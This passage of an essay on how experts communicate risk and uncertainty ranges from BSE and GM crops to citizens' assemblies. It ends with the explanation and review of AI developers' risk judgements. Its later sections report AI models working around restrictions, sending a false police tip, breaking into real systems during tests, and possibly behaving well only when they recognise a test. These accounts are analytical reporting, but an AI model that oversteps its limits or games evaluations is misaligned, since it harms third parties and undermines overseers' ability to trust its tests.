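| Trust in the number | −0.15 | −0.55 | −0.11 | −0.19 |
| Trust in its source | −0.03 | −0.21 | −0.04 | −0.09 |

An effect of −0.55 means that about 71 per cent of the people who saw no uncertainty trusted the number more than the average reader of the vague sentence did. For an effect of −0.15, the share is 56 per cent, and with no effect it would be 50 per cent. The small effects of a range on trust in the source could be due to chance.

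The fifth British experiment used a real article on the BBC News website, where 1,531 readers answered questions about a rise in unemployment. Adding a range had no detectable effect on their trust in the number or in the statisticians. In another study of 2,309 people in Britain, Kerr and colleagues found that ranges did no detectable harm to trust in either the current number of COVID-19 deaths or a forecast for the following week.

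So experts who can put a range on a number can publish the range with little risk of losing trust, at least for ordinary statistics. But ranges may preserve trust partly because many people take little notice of them. In one British experiment, readers learned that unemployment had fallen by 116,000, and those who also saw the range, from 17,000 to 215,000, trusted the figure about as much as those who didn't. The BBC article reported a rise from 3.8 to 3.9 per cent, with a range from 3.7 to 4.1, so unemployment might not have risen at all. A reader who understood these ranges should have trusted the headline figures less. In another of the experiments, doubling the width of the range made no clear difference to how uncertain the number seemed.

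The averages also hide disagreement. According to *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, between 25 and 49 per cent of people in earlier studies took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8 to 20 per cent took it as the opposite. One study of forecast COVID-19 deaths found that people who saw a range expressed less trust in scientists in general. Admitting uncertainty did not make people trust the experts more in any of these two teams' experiments.

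### What does "very likely" mean?

Experts often use probability words instead of numerical ranges. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reviews climate research for governments, has given its words fixed numerical meanings. "Likely" means a probability of at least 66 per cent and "very likely" at least 90 per cent, while "unlikely" means at most 33 per cent and "very unlikely" at most 10 per cent.

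In 2009 the psychologist David Budescu and two colleagues published a study in which 223 people read sentences from the panel's 2007 report and estimated the probability each one conveyed. Readers consistently gave answers closer to 50 per cent than the panel intended, even when they could see its definitions. Their answers also varied widely, partly according to their existing beliefs about climate change. In 2014 Budescu and other researchers reported the same pattern in 24 countries and 17 languages. Readers came closer to the intended meaning when the sentence itself included the numbers, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)", but many still misunderstood it.

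This kind of misreading can make people worry too little or too much. If scientists describe 20 statements as "very likely", and each has a 95 per cent chance of being true, they expect one to be wrong. A reader who takes "very likely" to mean 65 per cent will expect seven to be wrong, and may see little reason to act on any of them. Someone who takes "very unlikely" to mean a 30 per cent chance will be far more frightened of a rare accident than the expert meant.

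The panel's scale is also too coarse for most of the dangers that engineers argue about. Its lowest category, "exceptionally unlikely", covers all probabilities below 1 per cent. A core melt that happens once in 100 years of reactor operation and one that happens once in a million years would both fall at or below that boundary. Anyone explaining such risks therefore has to use numbers.

### Conclusions, confidence and reasons

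An expert can state a conclusion, such as "beef is safe", say how confident she is in it, and explain why she believes it, including what she has assumed. She can do any of these without the others. The experiments on ranges and vague words deal almost entirely with confidence.

The scientists who made the Cumbria forecast could have given a margin of error, such as "three weeks, give or take a week", and still been wrong by decades, because their mistake was about the soil. If they had said they were assuming caesium would behave as it does in clay, anyone who knew about peat could have objected. Some ecologists later told Wynne that they had known caesium behaves differently in peat and had warned the government, but that the physicists who dominated its advisory system ignored them.

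Britain set up the Food Standards Agency in 2000, partly in response to BSE. When the BSE inquiry reported, the agency promised openness, saying "when there is uncertainty and risk, we say so" (quoted in Just Food). *BSE in the UK* examines how the agency then handled the possibility of BSE in sheep. It finds that the agency had a real commitment to admitting uncertainty but was less successful at setting out the facts, value judgements and assumptions behind its advice.

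Experimental evidence on fuller explanations is limited. *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence* (Kerr, Schneider and colleagues, 2022) compared persuasive messages about COVID-19 vaccines and nuclear power with balanced ones that gave risks as well as benefits and described the quality of the evidence. Readers trusted the balanced messages at least as much as the persuasive ones. However, readers of the persuasive message about nuclear power supported nuclear power more than readers of the balanced one did, even though they found the message less trustworthy. An official who only wants people to agree may therefore prefer a persuasive message.

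Most people will never check an expert's reasoning, so they have to decide whom to believe in other ways. Wynne lists the tests the farmers used, including whether earlier predictions had worked, whether the scientists took notice of other people's knowledge and admitted mistakes, and whom they worked for. These are sensible tests, and the philosopher Alvin Goldman recommended some of them in 2001 for a novice choosing between two experts who disagree.

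Scientists do fairly well on some of these tests. In a survey of about 72,000 people in 68 countries, published in 2025, 78 per cent thought scientists were qualified to do important research and 57 per cent thought most of them were honest. Only 42 per cent thought scientists paid attention to other people's views, and the farmers had also complained that scientists did not.

Publishing the reasons for a judgement helps even people who don't read them, because journalists, rival experts and campaigners can check the reasons for them. But important reasons and caveats have to be where people will look. For example, the *Reactor Safety Study*'s caveat about later cancers was not in its charts.

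### Can candour do harm?

Opponents of a policy can use any doubt an expert admits. A tobacco company wrote in a 1969 memorandum that "doubt is our product", and the industry spent decades insisting that the evidence against smoking was incomplete. Magda Osman and two colleagues have argued that the push for openness about scientific uncertainty does more harm than good. Van der Bles and colleagues quote them as a contrast to their own results, but their experiments can't settle the matter, because participants read one article and answered questions without anyone campaigning to exploit the stated range.

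When experts admit uncertainty, giving a numerical range may limit how far opponents can exploit it. If experts say only that "there is some uncertainty", a campaigner can suggest that the real figure could be anything, but can't do so if they say "between 10 and 34 per cent". Experts who hide the uncertainty give opponents something better to exploit if they find out.

The hardest case for candour came up during the BSE crisis. Manufacturers used material from cattle to make some vaccines, so there was a remote chance that a vaccine could carry the disease. Officials judged that children would be in far more danger if their parents stopped vaccinating them, so they avoided saying anything that might cause alarm. Phillips thought their fear that parents would stop may well have been realistic.

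An invented example shows how strong their argument was. Suppose that a million children are due for a vaccine, and that an announcement would lead 1 per cent of parents to refuse it. If the diseases it prevents kill 1 in 5,000 unvaccinated children, the announcement costs two lives:

1,000,000 × 1/100 × 1/5,000 = 2

If the chance of a fatal infection from the vaccine itself is 1 in 10 million, vaccinating all million children would be expected to cause only 0.1 deaths. Silence looks much safer as long as the secret holds. If it comes out, and 10 per cent of parents then refuse because they no longer believe the government, 20 lives would be lost. On these figures, silence saves lives only if the chance of discovery is below about 1 in 10.

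The inquiry struggled to decide whether to endorse the officials' silence. It finally chose not to, reasoning that people will learn to trust information about risk only if they get the truth, "warts and all". This is a prediction about how trust grows over many years. The experiments measured trust a few minutes after people had read a paragraph, so they can't show whether the inquiry was right.

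## Should people who are not experts take part in judging risk?

Even when experts explain their reasons well, they still make the judgement themselves. But many STS scholars want the people who will live with a risk to help judge it, and they give three different reasons. Daniel Fiorino, who worked at the EPA, published a similar list of reasons in 1990.

One argument for including non-experts is that people have a right to a say in risks that others impose on them. A family living beside a planned chemical plant has this right whether or not it understands chemistry, just as people can vote without understanding economics. But the argument doesn't determine how much of a say the family should have. If 50 families object to a landfill that 500,000 people need, letting those families decide alone would ignore the interests of everyone else.

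Another argument for including people who are not experts is that people without scientific training sometimes know things that experts don't, as the Cumbrian farmers knew how hill sheep behave when fenced in. This is a reason to invite people with relevant knowledge, who may be a small part of the public.

Finally, people may be more willing to accept a decision if they took part in it. This argument appealed to British officials after the BSE crisis. IIED, a development research institute, quotes Sir Robert May, the government's chief scientific adviser at the time, who wanted the "full messy process" of reaching a scientific understanding "spilled out into the open". People who are left out may also find other ways to stop a technology. In 1998 a small American company patented a way to make crops produce sterile seed, so that farmers would have to buy new seed every year. When rumours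 spread that Monsanto would buy the company, activists named the technique "Terminator" and campaigned against it worldwide until Monsanto backed down.

Jasanoff (2003), in *Technologies of Humility*, treats the Terminator campaign as a kind of technology assessment by the public. She supports participation but doubts that it reliably calms disputes. Research has consistently found that openness can make disputes worse by giving each side more material to use against the other. Good evidence of the benefits of participation is also scarce. Rowe, Horlick-Jones and colleagues (2005), in *Difficulties in evaluating public engagement initiatives*, note that researchers have rarely evaluated public engagement rigorously. Officials who mainly want acceptance may also be tempted to consult the public after they have already decided.

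### Four questions about a pesticide

Jasanoff thinks public meetings alone are not enough. People may lack the time or knowledge to take part, and the meetings may come too late to consider alternatives. If the organisers will discuss only risk figures, someone who doubts that a product is needed at all cannot raise that doubt. Jasanoff calls methods such as risk assessment and cost-benefit analysis "technologies of hubris", because they concentrate on what analysts know and can make an incomplete analysis look complete. She wants governments to add "technologies of humility", habits of thought for dealing with what people cannot predict or control. These would cover framing, vulnerability, distribution and learning.

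Framing is how people define a problem. In an invented example, a regulator is deciding whether to allow a new pesticide on strawberries that seasonal workers pick by hand. The regulator would normally ask how much of the pesticide a picker can safely absorb. This question leaves out combined exposures, and Jasanoff makes the same complaint about chemical testing in general. If the pickers absorb five similar pesticides, each at half its safe limit, and the effects add up, they are getting two and a half times a safe dose, even though each pesticide passes its own test. The regulator could also ask whether growers need another pesticide.

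To judge vulnerability, the regulator has to ask who is likely to be hurt, and why. Analysts often sort people by biology, for example into children and adults. They could easily overlook a picker who lives in a caravan beside the field, can't read the warning label and fears losing her job if she refuses to work just after spraying. The pickers are well placed to explain these circumstances.

Distribution concerns who gains and who loses. Growers lose fewer strawberries and shoppers pay less, while the pickers bear most of the risk. Jasanoff complains that governments tend to leave these questions to ethics committees, which they consult at the end, mainly to reassure the public. By then the manufacturer has spent its money and has little reason to develop something else.

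Learning from experience is hard because people can interpret the same experience in different ways. Suppose that some pickers fall ill in the first summer. The manufacturer says they should have worn protective suits, and the pickers say nobody can work in a suit at 30°C. The medical records fit both accounts, but the manufacturer's account suggests better training and the pickers' suggests a ban. Jasanoff wants societies to compare such explanations openly. She thinks the chemical industry learned too little from Bhopal, where gas from an American-designed factory killed thousands of people in India in 1984. The industry improved its accounting and its communication about risk, but developed no new way to assess the danger of moving a technology to a country with a very different industrial culture.

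These questions would probably improve the regulator's decision, but they don't provide a way to weigh the answers. If a ban would put the growers out of business and the pickers out of work, somebody still has to decide whether to impose it. Jasanoff herself says her four subjects have "untested force".

*Understanding Risk*, a 1996 report from the US National Research Council edited by Paul Stern and Harvey Fineberg, recommended alternating between analysis and deliberation. In analysis, experts use systematic methods, such as measurement and modelling, to answer questions of fact. In deliberation, officials, scientists and the people affected discuss what matters to them and what the analysts should study. The analysts then report their results to the group, which may ask them to study something else.

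In the strawberry case, officials would meet growers, pickers and toxicologists before anyone began an assessment. If the pickers mentioned the caravans, analysts would take measurements there, and might find little pesticide in the air but a lot on the clothes that pickers wear home. At the next meeting, the group could discuss showers and laundries, which nobody had thought of before.

The council's 1983 scheme considered values mainly after the assessment, when managers decided what to do. By then the assessors might have spent years on the wrong question. Alternating between analysis and discussion avoids this but takes time, and the council accepted that routine decisions need less of it. A manufacturer that benefits from delay can keep asking for more analysis, while pickers who lose a day's wages for every meeting may stop coming.

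### GM Nation

In the summer of 2003 the British government sponsored a national public debate, called GM Nation?, on whether farmers should grow genetically modified (GM) crops commercially. Horlick-Jones, Walls and colleagues, the debate's official evaluators, report in *On evaluating the GM Nation?* (2006) that the government promised to take lay people's views into account alongside those of its expert advisers. Separate reviews covered the science and the economics.

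The Open University's *Achieving public dialogue* describes the design. Workshops, mostly of people who were not active in the GM dispute, chose the topics. Six large regional meetings followed, and then between 400 and 700 smaller ones that anyone could attend. People sent in about 37,000 feedback forms. The organisers also set up ten small groups of people with little knowledge of the dispute and little involvement in it, to compare them with the people who had chosen to take part. Each group met twice, two weeks apart.

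Just over half of the participants in the open debate wanted no GM crops in Britain under any circumstances. The final report concluded that "people are generally uneasy about GM" and that few supported growing the crops soon.

The forms came from fewer than 1 in 1,000 British adults, all of whom had chosen to send one. Just after the debate, the evaluators commissioned a representative survey of 1,363 people. According to Ipsos' *GM Food*, 36 per cent opposed GM food, 13 per cent supported it and 39 per cent did neither. The survey also found a good deal of ambivalence, as 85 per cent thought that people knew too little about the long-term effects on health, but 56 per cent agreed that GM crops could benefit developing countries. Pidgeon, Poortinga and colleagues (2005), in *Using Surveys in Public Participation Processes for Risk Decision Making*, compared the survey with more than 36,000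 of the forms and concluded that the forms did not fully represent public opinion.

A modest difference in enthusiasm can have a large effect on who takes part. Suppose that 36 per cent of the public oppose GM crops, and that opponents are twice as likely as everyone else to send in a form. The share of forms from opponents will be:

(36 × 2) / (36 × 2 + 64) = 53 per cent

Collecting ten times as many forms would not correct this. However, the debate's official aim, quoted in *Science policy and society* (Gaskell, 2004), was to inform the government about "the nature and spectrum of the public's views". Volunteers can reveal the range of objections well, because people with strong objections tend to turn up. To find out how many people share each objection, the government needed a survey. The final report was right that opponents outnumbered supporters, but the open debate made outright opposition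 look more common than it was.

The small groups also wanted to delay GM crops, though they were less inclined to reject them permanently. As their members learned more over the two weeks, they became more convinced of some benefits, especially in medicine, and more worried about the risks. This fits poorly with the deficit model, although ten groups are too few to show how the whole country would react to the same information.

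A committee of MPs called the debate "an opportunity missed" in *Conduct of the GM public debate* (TSO, 2003). It blamed the government for providing too little money and setting an "absurdly tight deadline", so important scientific and economic findings came out too late for people to discuss.

In March 2004 the environment secretary, Margaret Beckett, agreed in principle to one crop, a GM maize, on two conditions. Ministers turned down GM beet and oilseed rape because field trials had found that the weedkillers farmers would use on them did more harm to wildlife than the usual ones. Campaigners complained that the government had ignored the debate (FoodNavigator, *UK agrees to GM crop, in principle*, 2004). Bayer gave up its maize within weeks. By mid-April, Scientists for Global Responsibility was welcoming the news that no GM crop was likely to be grown commercially in Britain for several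 years (*Approval and withdrawal of GM crops in the UK*, 2004).

Most participants therefore got the delay they wanted, but it is hard to see that the debate affected the decisions. The field trials gave ministers enough reason to refuse two crops and approve the third, and the company decided for itself what to do about the maize. The Open University says that nobody had agreed how the debate would be used in making policy, which made some participants cynical about its purpose.

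### Where should participation stop?

By 2002 STS scholars had produced many arguments for including more people in technical decisions. In *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, Collins and Evans (2002) complained that none of them explained where to stop. If scientists have no special access to the truth, as much STS research seemed to suggest, it is unclear why a government should prefer their advice to anyone else's.

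They answer that expertise is real and comes from experience, with or without a certificate. On this view, the Cumbrian farmers were experts, and calling them "lay experts" is confusing. A physicist who has never worked with sheep is no more qualified to advise on them than a shopkeeper.

Collins and Evans separate this expertise from having an interest in the outcome. If London financiers had bought the Cumbrian farms just before the Chernobyl accident and kept the farmers on as managers, the financiers would have had a right to be heard about any losses, because they owned the sheep. They could have sent a lawyer to speak for them. But the farmers would still have had all the knowledge about sheep, and no lawyer could have used it on their behalf.

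Collins and Evans also distinguish contributory expertise, the ability to do the work of a field, from interactional expertise, the ability to discuss it properly with specialists. The farmers could contribute but did not speak the scientists' language, and the scientists made little effort to learn from them. AIDS activists in San Francisco had more success in influencing drug trials after they learned the language of medical research. Collins and Evans suggest that groups like the farmers may need someone to translate for them.

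They think the public should sometimes have less influence, and give two examples from 1984. Britain's electricity board invited an audience to watch a train crash at high speed into a flask for carrying nuclear fuel. The flask survived, and the board's chairman said of the public, "If they're not convinced by this they won't be convinced by anything." Specialists noticed that the organisers had removed the wagon's wheels and the rails beyond the point of impact, and that leaving either in place might have made the crash worse. In the United States, NASA and the aviation regulator crashed an airliner carrying fuel that was supposed to reduce fires. Television viewers saw it burn and concluded the fuel had failed. But the crash was more severe than planned, and some experts thought the fire was less serious than it looked and some passengers could have escaped.

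These cases show that people can misjudge an experiment they have only watched. They are weaker evidence against participation, because the audience could not question the engineers or examine the design. Collins and Evans's other examples include the campaign for laetrile, a worthless cancer remedy, and the fall in British vaccination after a claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine caused autism. The vaccine case is harder for supporters of participation to answer, because parents had every right to be heard, but their worry was not evidence that the claim was true.

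Wynne (2008), in *Elephants in the rooms where publics encounter "science"?*, replies that Collins and Evans have misunderstood what many disputes are about. People often accept that scientists know more about the risk, but think the scientists are answering the wrong question. People may care more about who will control a technology, or whether they will have to depend on an institution they distrust. If officials treat the dispute as only about risk, anyone who still objects after hearing the figures will seem ignorant.

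Wynne gives an example in a 2013 interview in the Nordic journal NJSTS. When the European Food Safety Authority assessed GM crops, it compared them with ordinary intensive farming. A crop may do no more damage than intensive farming and still do more than farming designed to protect wildlife. Ecologists can work out how much damage each kind of farming does, but their expertise can't determine which one Europe should use as its standard. Wynne thinks this choice should be made through democratic politics, with scientists informing it.

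Jasanoff objected in *Breaking the Waves in Science Studies* (2003) that nobody can identify experts neutrally, because institutions and national traditions influence who counts as one. She also argued that the public has to oversee experts, regardless of how much it knows, because a powerful institution may keep using a bad assumption until an outsider challenges it. Her point about national traditions is well supported, but a minister dealing with contaminated sheep has to choose advisers quickly and still needs some way to choose well.

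Collins and Evans can accept much of this criticism. They always gave the public a political role, and they say that scientists working on BSE and GM crops may not have been asked the questions the public cared about. *Expertise revisited II*, a later paper on the same theory, separates the political framing of a question from its technical formulation. But framing choices are often hidden in technical work, as the comparison with intensive farming was, and politicians can't debate a choice they haven't noticed. It seems reasonable to let only people with relevant experience answer whether a GM crop kills more wild plants than ordinary maize, while letting anyone ask why ordinary maize is the comparison. To question the comparison, outsiders need to see the assessment while there is still time to change it.

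### Citizens' assemblies on AI

Collins and Evans thought that users of cars and personal computers had expertise in them, and the same is presumably true of people who use chatbots every day. Using a chatbot teaches them little about whether a model could break into a well-defended network. But they have as much right as anyone to help decide how much danger is acceptable, and most have had no part in that decision.

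Some organisers have turned to citizens' assemblies and juries, in which a small group chosen to resemble the population hears evidence, discusses it and makes recommendations. Choosing participants this way avoids most of the problem GM Nation had with volunteers. Involve's *What the public say*, which draws on 13 British dialogues on science and technology, reports that ordinary people can absorb difficult information and give considered advice. Involve is not neutral, because it promotes such exercises, but the cases of the Cumbrian farmers and the AIDS activists also suggest that people can follow complicated science when it matters to them.

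In Ireland, IPPOSI, a platform for patient groups, scientists and industry, organised a jury of 24 people that met between September and December 2024 to consider AI in healthcare. According to The Irish Times' *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector* (2025), the jury asked for strong laws and regulation to make sure that the health service uses AI ethically and keeps people at the centre of care. The jurors also called AI "a defining opportunity for Ireland".

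A larger assembly met in French-speaking Switzerland in November 2025 to discuss what role AI should have in society. Its 40 members agreed on 20 proposals, which the EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) presents alongside a survey of 734 residents. The survey can indicate how common an opinion is, which 40 people cannot do reliably, but the assembly gives people time to work out what they would change.

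Even a carefully chosen small group can miss a minority. If 1 person in 10 holds a certain view, and the organisers pick members at random, the chance that nobody in the group holds it is:

0.9²⁴ ≈ 8 per cent for 24 people

0.9⁴⁰ ≈ 1.5 per cent for 40 people

Organisers can reserve places by age, sex or region, but they can't do so for a view they don't know exists.

In spring 2026, the University of Edinburgh held a one-day assembly of 99 stakeholders. The university's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* reports that the stakeholders' proposals for the Scottish and British governments covered AI skills, national infrastructure, health data and democratic oversight, and included a call for a citizens' assembly. In Collins and Evans's terms, stakeholders may bring both expertise and interests, but they can't stand in for the general public, which may be why this group wanted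 the public consulted.

None of these organisers could oblige a government to act. EPFL AI Center's *Citizen's Assembly on AI* describes the Swiss assembly's purpose as producing knowledge, helping citizens to think critically and encouraging public debate, none of which requires changing a law. Other proposals are for global deliberation, whose results no single government could carry out. A report by Connected by Data, summarised in The Living Library's *Global citizen deliberation on artificial intelligence*, offers five options, including an independent global assembly and citizens' reviews of AI summits and scientific reports.

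A committee of the Irish parliament wants the government to hold an official national citizens’ assembly on AI. The 85 recommendations in its first interim report included an assembly on AI policy and ethics (Irish Legal News, *Call for citizens’ assembly on AI policy and ethics*). In June 2026 it asked again, this time for one on AI, digitalisation and technology, according to *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a press release from Fine Gael, one of the governing parties. The government can refuse, and it could also reject whatever an assembly recommended, but Irish governments have acted on such advice before. In 2017 an official assembly recommended changing the country’s abortion law, and the government held a referendum the next year.

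## How do AI developers and scientists explain their risk judgements?

Somebody has to explain a judgement about AI risk before a citizens' jury or anyone else can question it. When a company releases a frontier model, it usually publishes a system card, a report on what the model can do and how it behaved in safety tests. Anthropic also publishes risk reports, in which it argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Outside organisations review some of these documents, and an international group of scientists summarises the research for governments.

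### System cards

Developers write each system card for customers, researchers, officials and journalists. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for two of its Claude models covers the safety tests the company promised in its scaling policy, how the models respond to people who break its usage rules, and signs of misalignment. It also covers reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without really doing the task. Readers who can use the released model can repeat some of these tests, for instance by asking it for forbidden help. But outsiders can't test a version without safeguards unless the company gives them access.

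Companies sometimes let outsiders contribute. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models, assessed how well Claude Mythos 5.1 could do AI research. METR (2026) explains that it drafted the summary for the system card, Anthropic could then edit it, and METR approved the final text. Most of the evidence came from Anthropic, which supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR ran a few tests of its own during ten working days of access. It could hardly have checked all 212 scores in that time, so its conclusion depended heavily on Anthropic reporting them honestly. Someone who saw only the words "independent evaluation" would probably expect a more thorough check.

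### From "somewhat unlikely" to "very unlikely"

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers misalignment, automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. On misalignment, Anthropic builds its case from eight claims, mostly using words such as "low" and "unlikely". One is that its models are "very unlikely" to have a severe, unnoticed misalignment that affects their behaviour generally.

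Anthropic gives four arguments for this claim, based on its experience with earlier models, its experience with training processes designed to go wrong, the way it trained the current models, and its tests of how they behave. No argument by itself supports a judgement stronger than "unlikely", and two support only "somewhat unlikely", so a reader has to combine them to reach "very unlikely".

Suppose that experience with earlier models suggests a 10 per cent chance of hidden misalignment, and that tests would miss 1 misaligned model in 5. If a model passes the tests, the chance falls to about 2 per cent. But a misaligned model that can recognise tests might behave well only during them. The tests would miss nearly every such model, and the chance would stay close to 10 per cent. Even the 10 per cent would be doubtful, because Anthropic learned about its earlier models partly from similar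 tests. Both kinds of evidence could fail for the same reason, as two pumps do when they share a power supply. Anthropic lists this problem among the report's limitations, saying that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

The report also includes Claude's own review of the assessment. Claude may well find mistakes in the argument, but its approval is weak evidence for the conclusion, because a misaligned model would have a motive to approve.

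Anthropic does publish things that embarrass it. In a report on an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, it admitted to errors that showed a standard of rigour "insufficient for more capable future models". In August it raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", and most journalists led with that. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* drew attention to an admission further into the document that, for eleven months, the company had not screened its contractors' chats with the filters that are supposed to stop a model from helping someone build a biological weapon. A company that only wanted to reassure people would have left this out, though the admission is in the fourth section of a 186-page report and few people read that far.

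### Why METR thought the risk was low

In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the misalignment section for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk of a catastrophe had been low in July. They thought so mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training.

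The reason for the rating matters more here than the rating itself. Risk kept low by safeguards may stay low when the next model arrives, but the argument that models aren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe weakens with each improvement. When the review appeared, Anthropic had already published the system card for Mythos 5.1, a newer model than those reviewed.

Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. This criticism is serious because a "low" rating is weak evidence of safety if the method nearly always produces it. Suppose that a company's method rates every safe model as low-risk, but also 8 out of 10 dangerous ones. Someone who thought a model equally likely to be safe or dangerous should respond to a "low" rating by raising the chance that it is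 safe from 50 per cent to only 56 per cent.

METR read the internal version of the report, which included examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public one. These examples led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. For example, a hypothetical company might publish ten incidents that its monitors caught and withhold ten more, of which they caught four. The public would see a perfect record, although a reviewer with access to all 20 incidents would see that the monitors caught only 14. The published record would mislead people even if the company had a good reason to withhold each of the ten.

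METR describes its review as "relatively lightweight", and it relied entirely on Anthropic's report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but did neither. METR made small changes after hearing Anthropic's comments and says that none altered its conclusions.

### Three agreements

METR published two other reviews of Anthropic's risk reports in 2026, both about whether AI might automate research dangerously fast. In May, METR (2026) criticised a survey of how people at Anthropic used the model because the sample was small, the possible answers were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report alone, but it agreed because later evidence, including its own tests, indicated that the model could not do the research. METR gave its November verdict in *Review of the "Risks from automated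 R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026).

| Review | Danger | METR's view of Anthropic's conclusion | METR's main criticism |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | Automated research | Agreed that the risk was very low | The report's evidence did not establish this |
| October | Misalignment | Agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low | The report could not confidently rule out misalignment |
| November | Automated research | Agreed that the risk was low | The models may already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold |

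The threshold in the last row is whether AI has doubled the speed of progress. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares what Anthropic told the public in August with what it told METR. Anthropic said publicly that AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". It told METR that its central estimate was just below two and that it was "plausible" the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators, so an error of 2 per cent would have been enough to pass the threshold. The public statement matched Anthropic's best estimate, much as "unlikely" was accurate in L'Aquila, but it left out how close that estimate was to the threshold.

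METR says in a companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions and a table of what it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing but can't assess it.

METR may have agreed with Anthropic all three times because Anthropic was right. It may also find it easier to criticise a company's evidence than to contradict its conclusion. Gyges (2026) answers "No" to the question in his title, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can take back any authority it grants. He also quotes METR's statement that some of its employees have "strong social ties" to people at AI companies, and points out that an accountant with such ties might have to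 withdraw from an audit.

The terms have improved since the October review. Kanehiro Akinai (2026) reports that on 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have near-employee access and that it would have no veto over the publication of their risk analysis. Anthropic could still remove confidential information, as it did in November, and it can presumably end the arrangement. But METR has said publicly that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate and that one of its thresholds may have been crossed, which a captured reviewer would be unlikely to do.

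### A false tip to the police

In July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic described the case on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which covers Claude's actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

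The tip did little damage because it was marked as spam, so "minimal" is a fair description of the harm. The police nevertheless called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", as Fortune and The Business Times reported in October. The company was judging the harm done, but the police also had to consider that a false lead can waste detectives' time, and that they could not look for others until somebody told them what had happened. A company that ranks incidents only by the harm they did will put this one near the bottom and see no hurry to report it.

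On 30 July, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude had broken into real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this search had overlooked a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident. The company then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no other incident as serious. The revised count of four is therefore much better supported than the original count of three.

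Anthropic's explanation of such incidents also changed. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, quotes a critic's complaint that Anthropic had written to Congress blaming the misconfiguration "rather than evidence of misaligned goals", and later walked the letter back. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, accepted that the company could have handled the letter better.

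A later experiment made the explanation in the letter harder to defend. When researchers edited a transcript to make it clearer that the target was real, Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged that real harm was more likely but still attacked. Anthropic now calls the models' actions misaligned, although it stresses that they never tried to hide them and kept to the exercise they were given. It has published the transcript so outsiders can judge whether they agree, which is about as close as an AI company can come to letting the farmers watch the radiation measurements being taken.

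### "Not an immediate threat"

On 5 December Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said that the weaknesses "aren't an immediate threat to the public" and do not affect the new American standards for encryption that quantum computers cannot break. They did not name the affected algorithms, describe their methods or say exactly when they made the discoveries. They had consulted the US government on what to disclose and when.

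In July, Anthropic alone had made a similar announcement with far more detail. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) named HAWK, a proposed digital signature method, and described how to attack it. Other cryptographers could run the attack on a weakened version of HAWK and check whether it recovered the secret keys. HAWK's designers withdrew the proposal the next day. Publishing the attack put nobody in danger because nobody was relying on HAWK yet. But the December weaknesses are in cryptography that people use now, and a full explanation might help criminals before anyone could replace it.

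Secrecy was therefore reasonable, but it left the public with little information beyond the word "immediate". The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) notes that on 2 December the National Security Agency called the discoveries "a significant threat", while a statement by three federal bodies the same day found no immediate and widespread threat. Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two. Both may be true, since a danger can be serious without being imminent. Somebody might also record encrypted messages today and read them once the method becomes known. CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (2026) took the statement as a strong sign that no "cryptography apocalypse" was imminent. A hospital deciding whether to replace its systems this year or in 2030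 would need to know whether "not immediate" means months or decades.

People could still check a few things. Both companies had planned to make their own switch to the new standards several years from now, but have moved it to the first half of 2027, which is expensive and suggests that they take the weaknesses seriously. The Record reported in December that Britain's cybersecurity agency, after a briefing from the United States, had confirmed that the discovery was real and also saw no immediate threat. Unlike the officials who said that beef was safe, the companies told people what precaution to take.

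The December statement leaves out two things it could have included without helping an attacker. One is a date for publishing the methods, or the conditions that would have to be met first. The other is a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the full technical report. When the report was released, anyone could recalculate the code and confirm that nobody had rewritten the report in the meantime.

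Companies have less claim to secrecy when they are protecting their business than when they are preventing misuse, because everybody benefits when a company hides instructions for a weapon, but commercial secrecy mainly benefits the company. Anthropic says it removes text from its risk reports if the text might help someone misuse a model or is commercially sensitive. It described its November redactions as a way to avoid speeding up other AI developers. That reason can be both public and commercial, since a company that worries about a race has a public reason to avoid helping its rivals as well as a business one. Readers can't tell from a redaction which reason the company had for making it.

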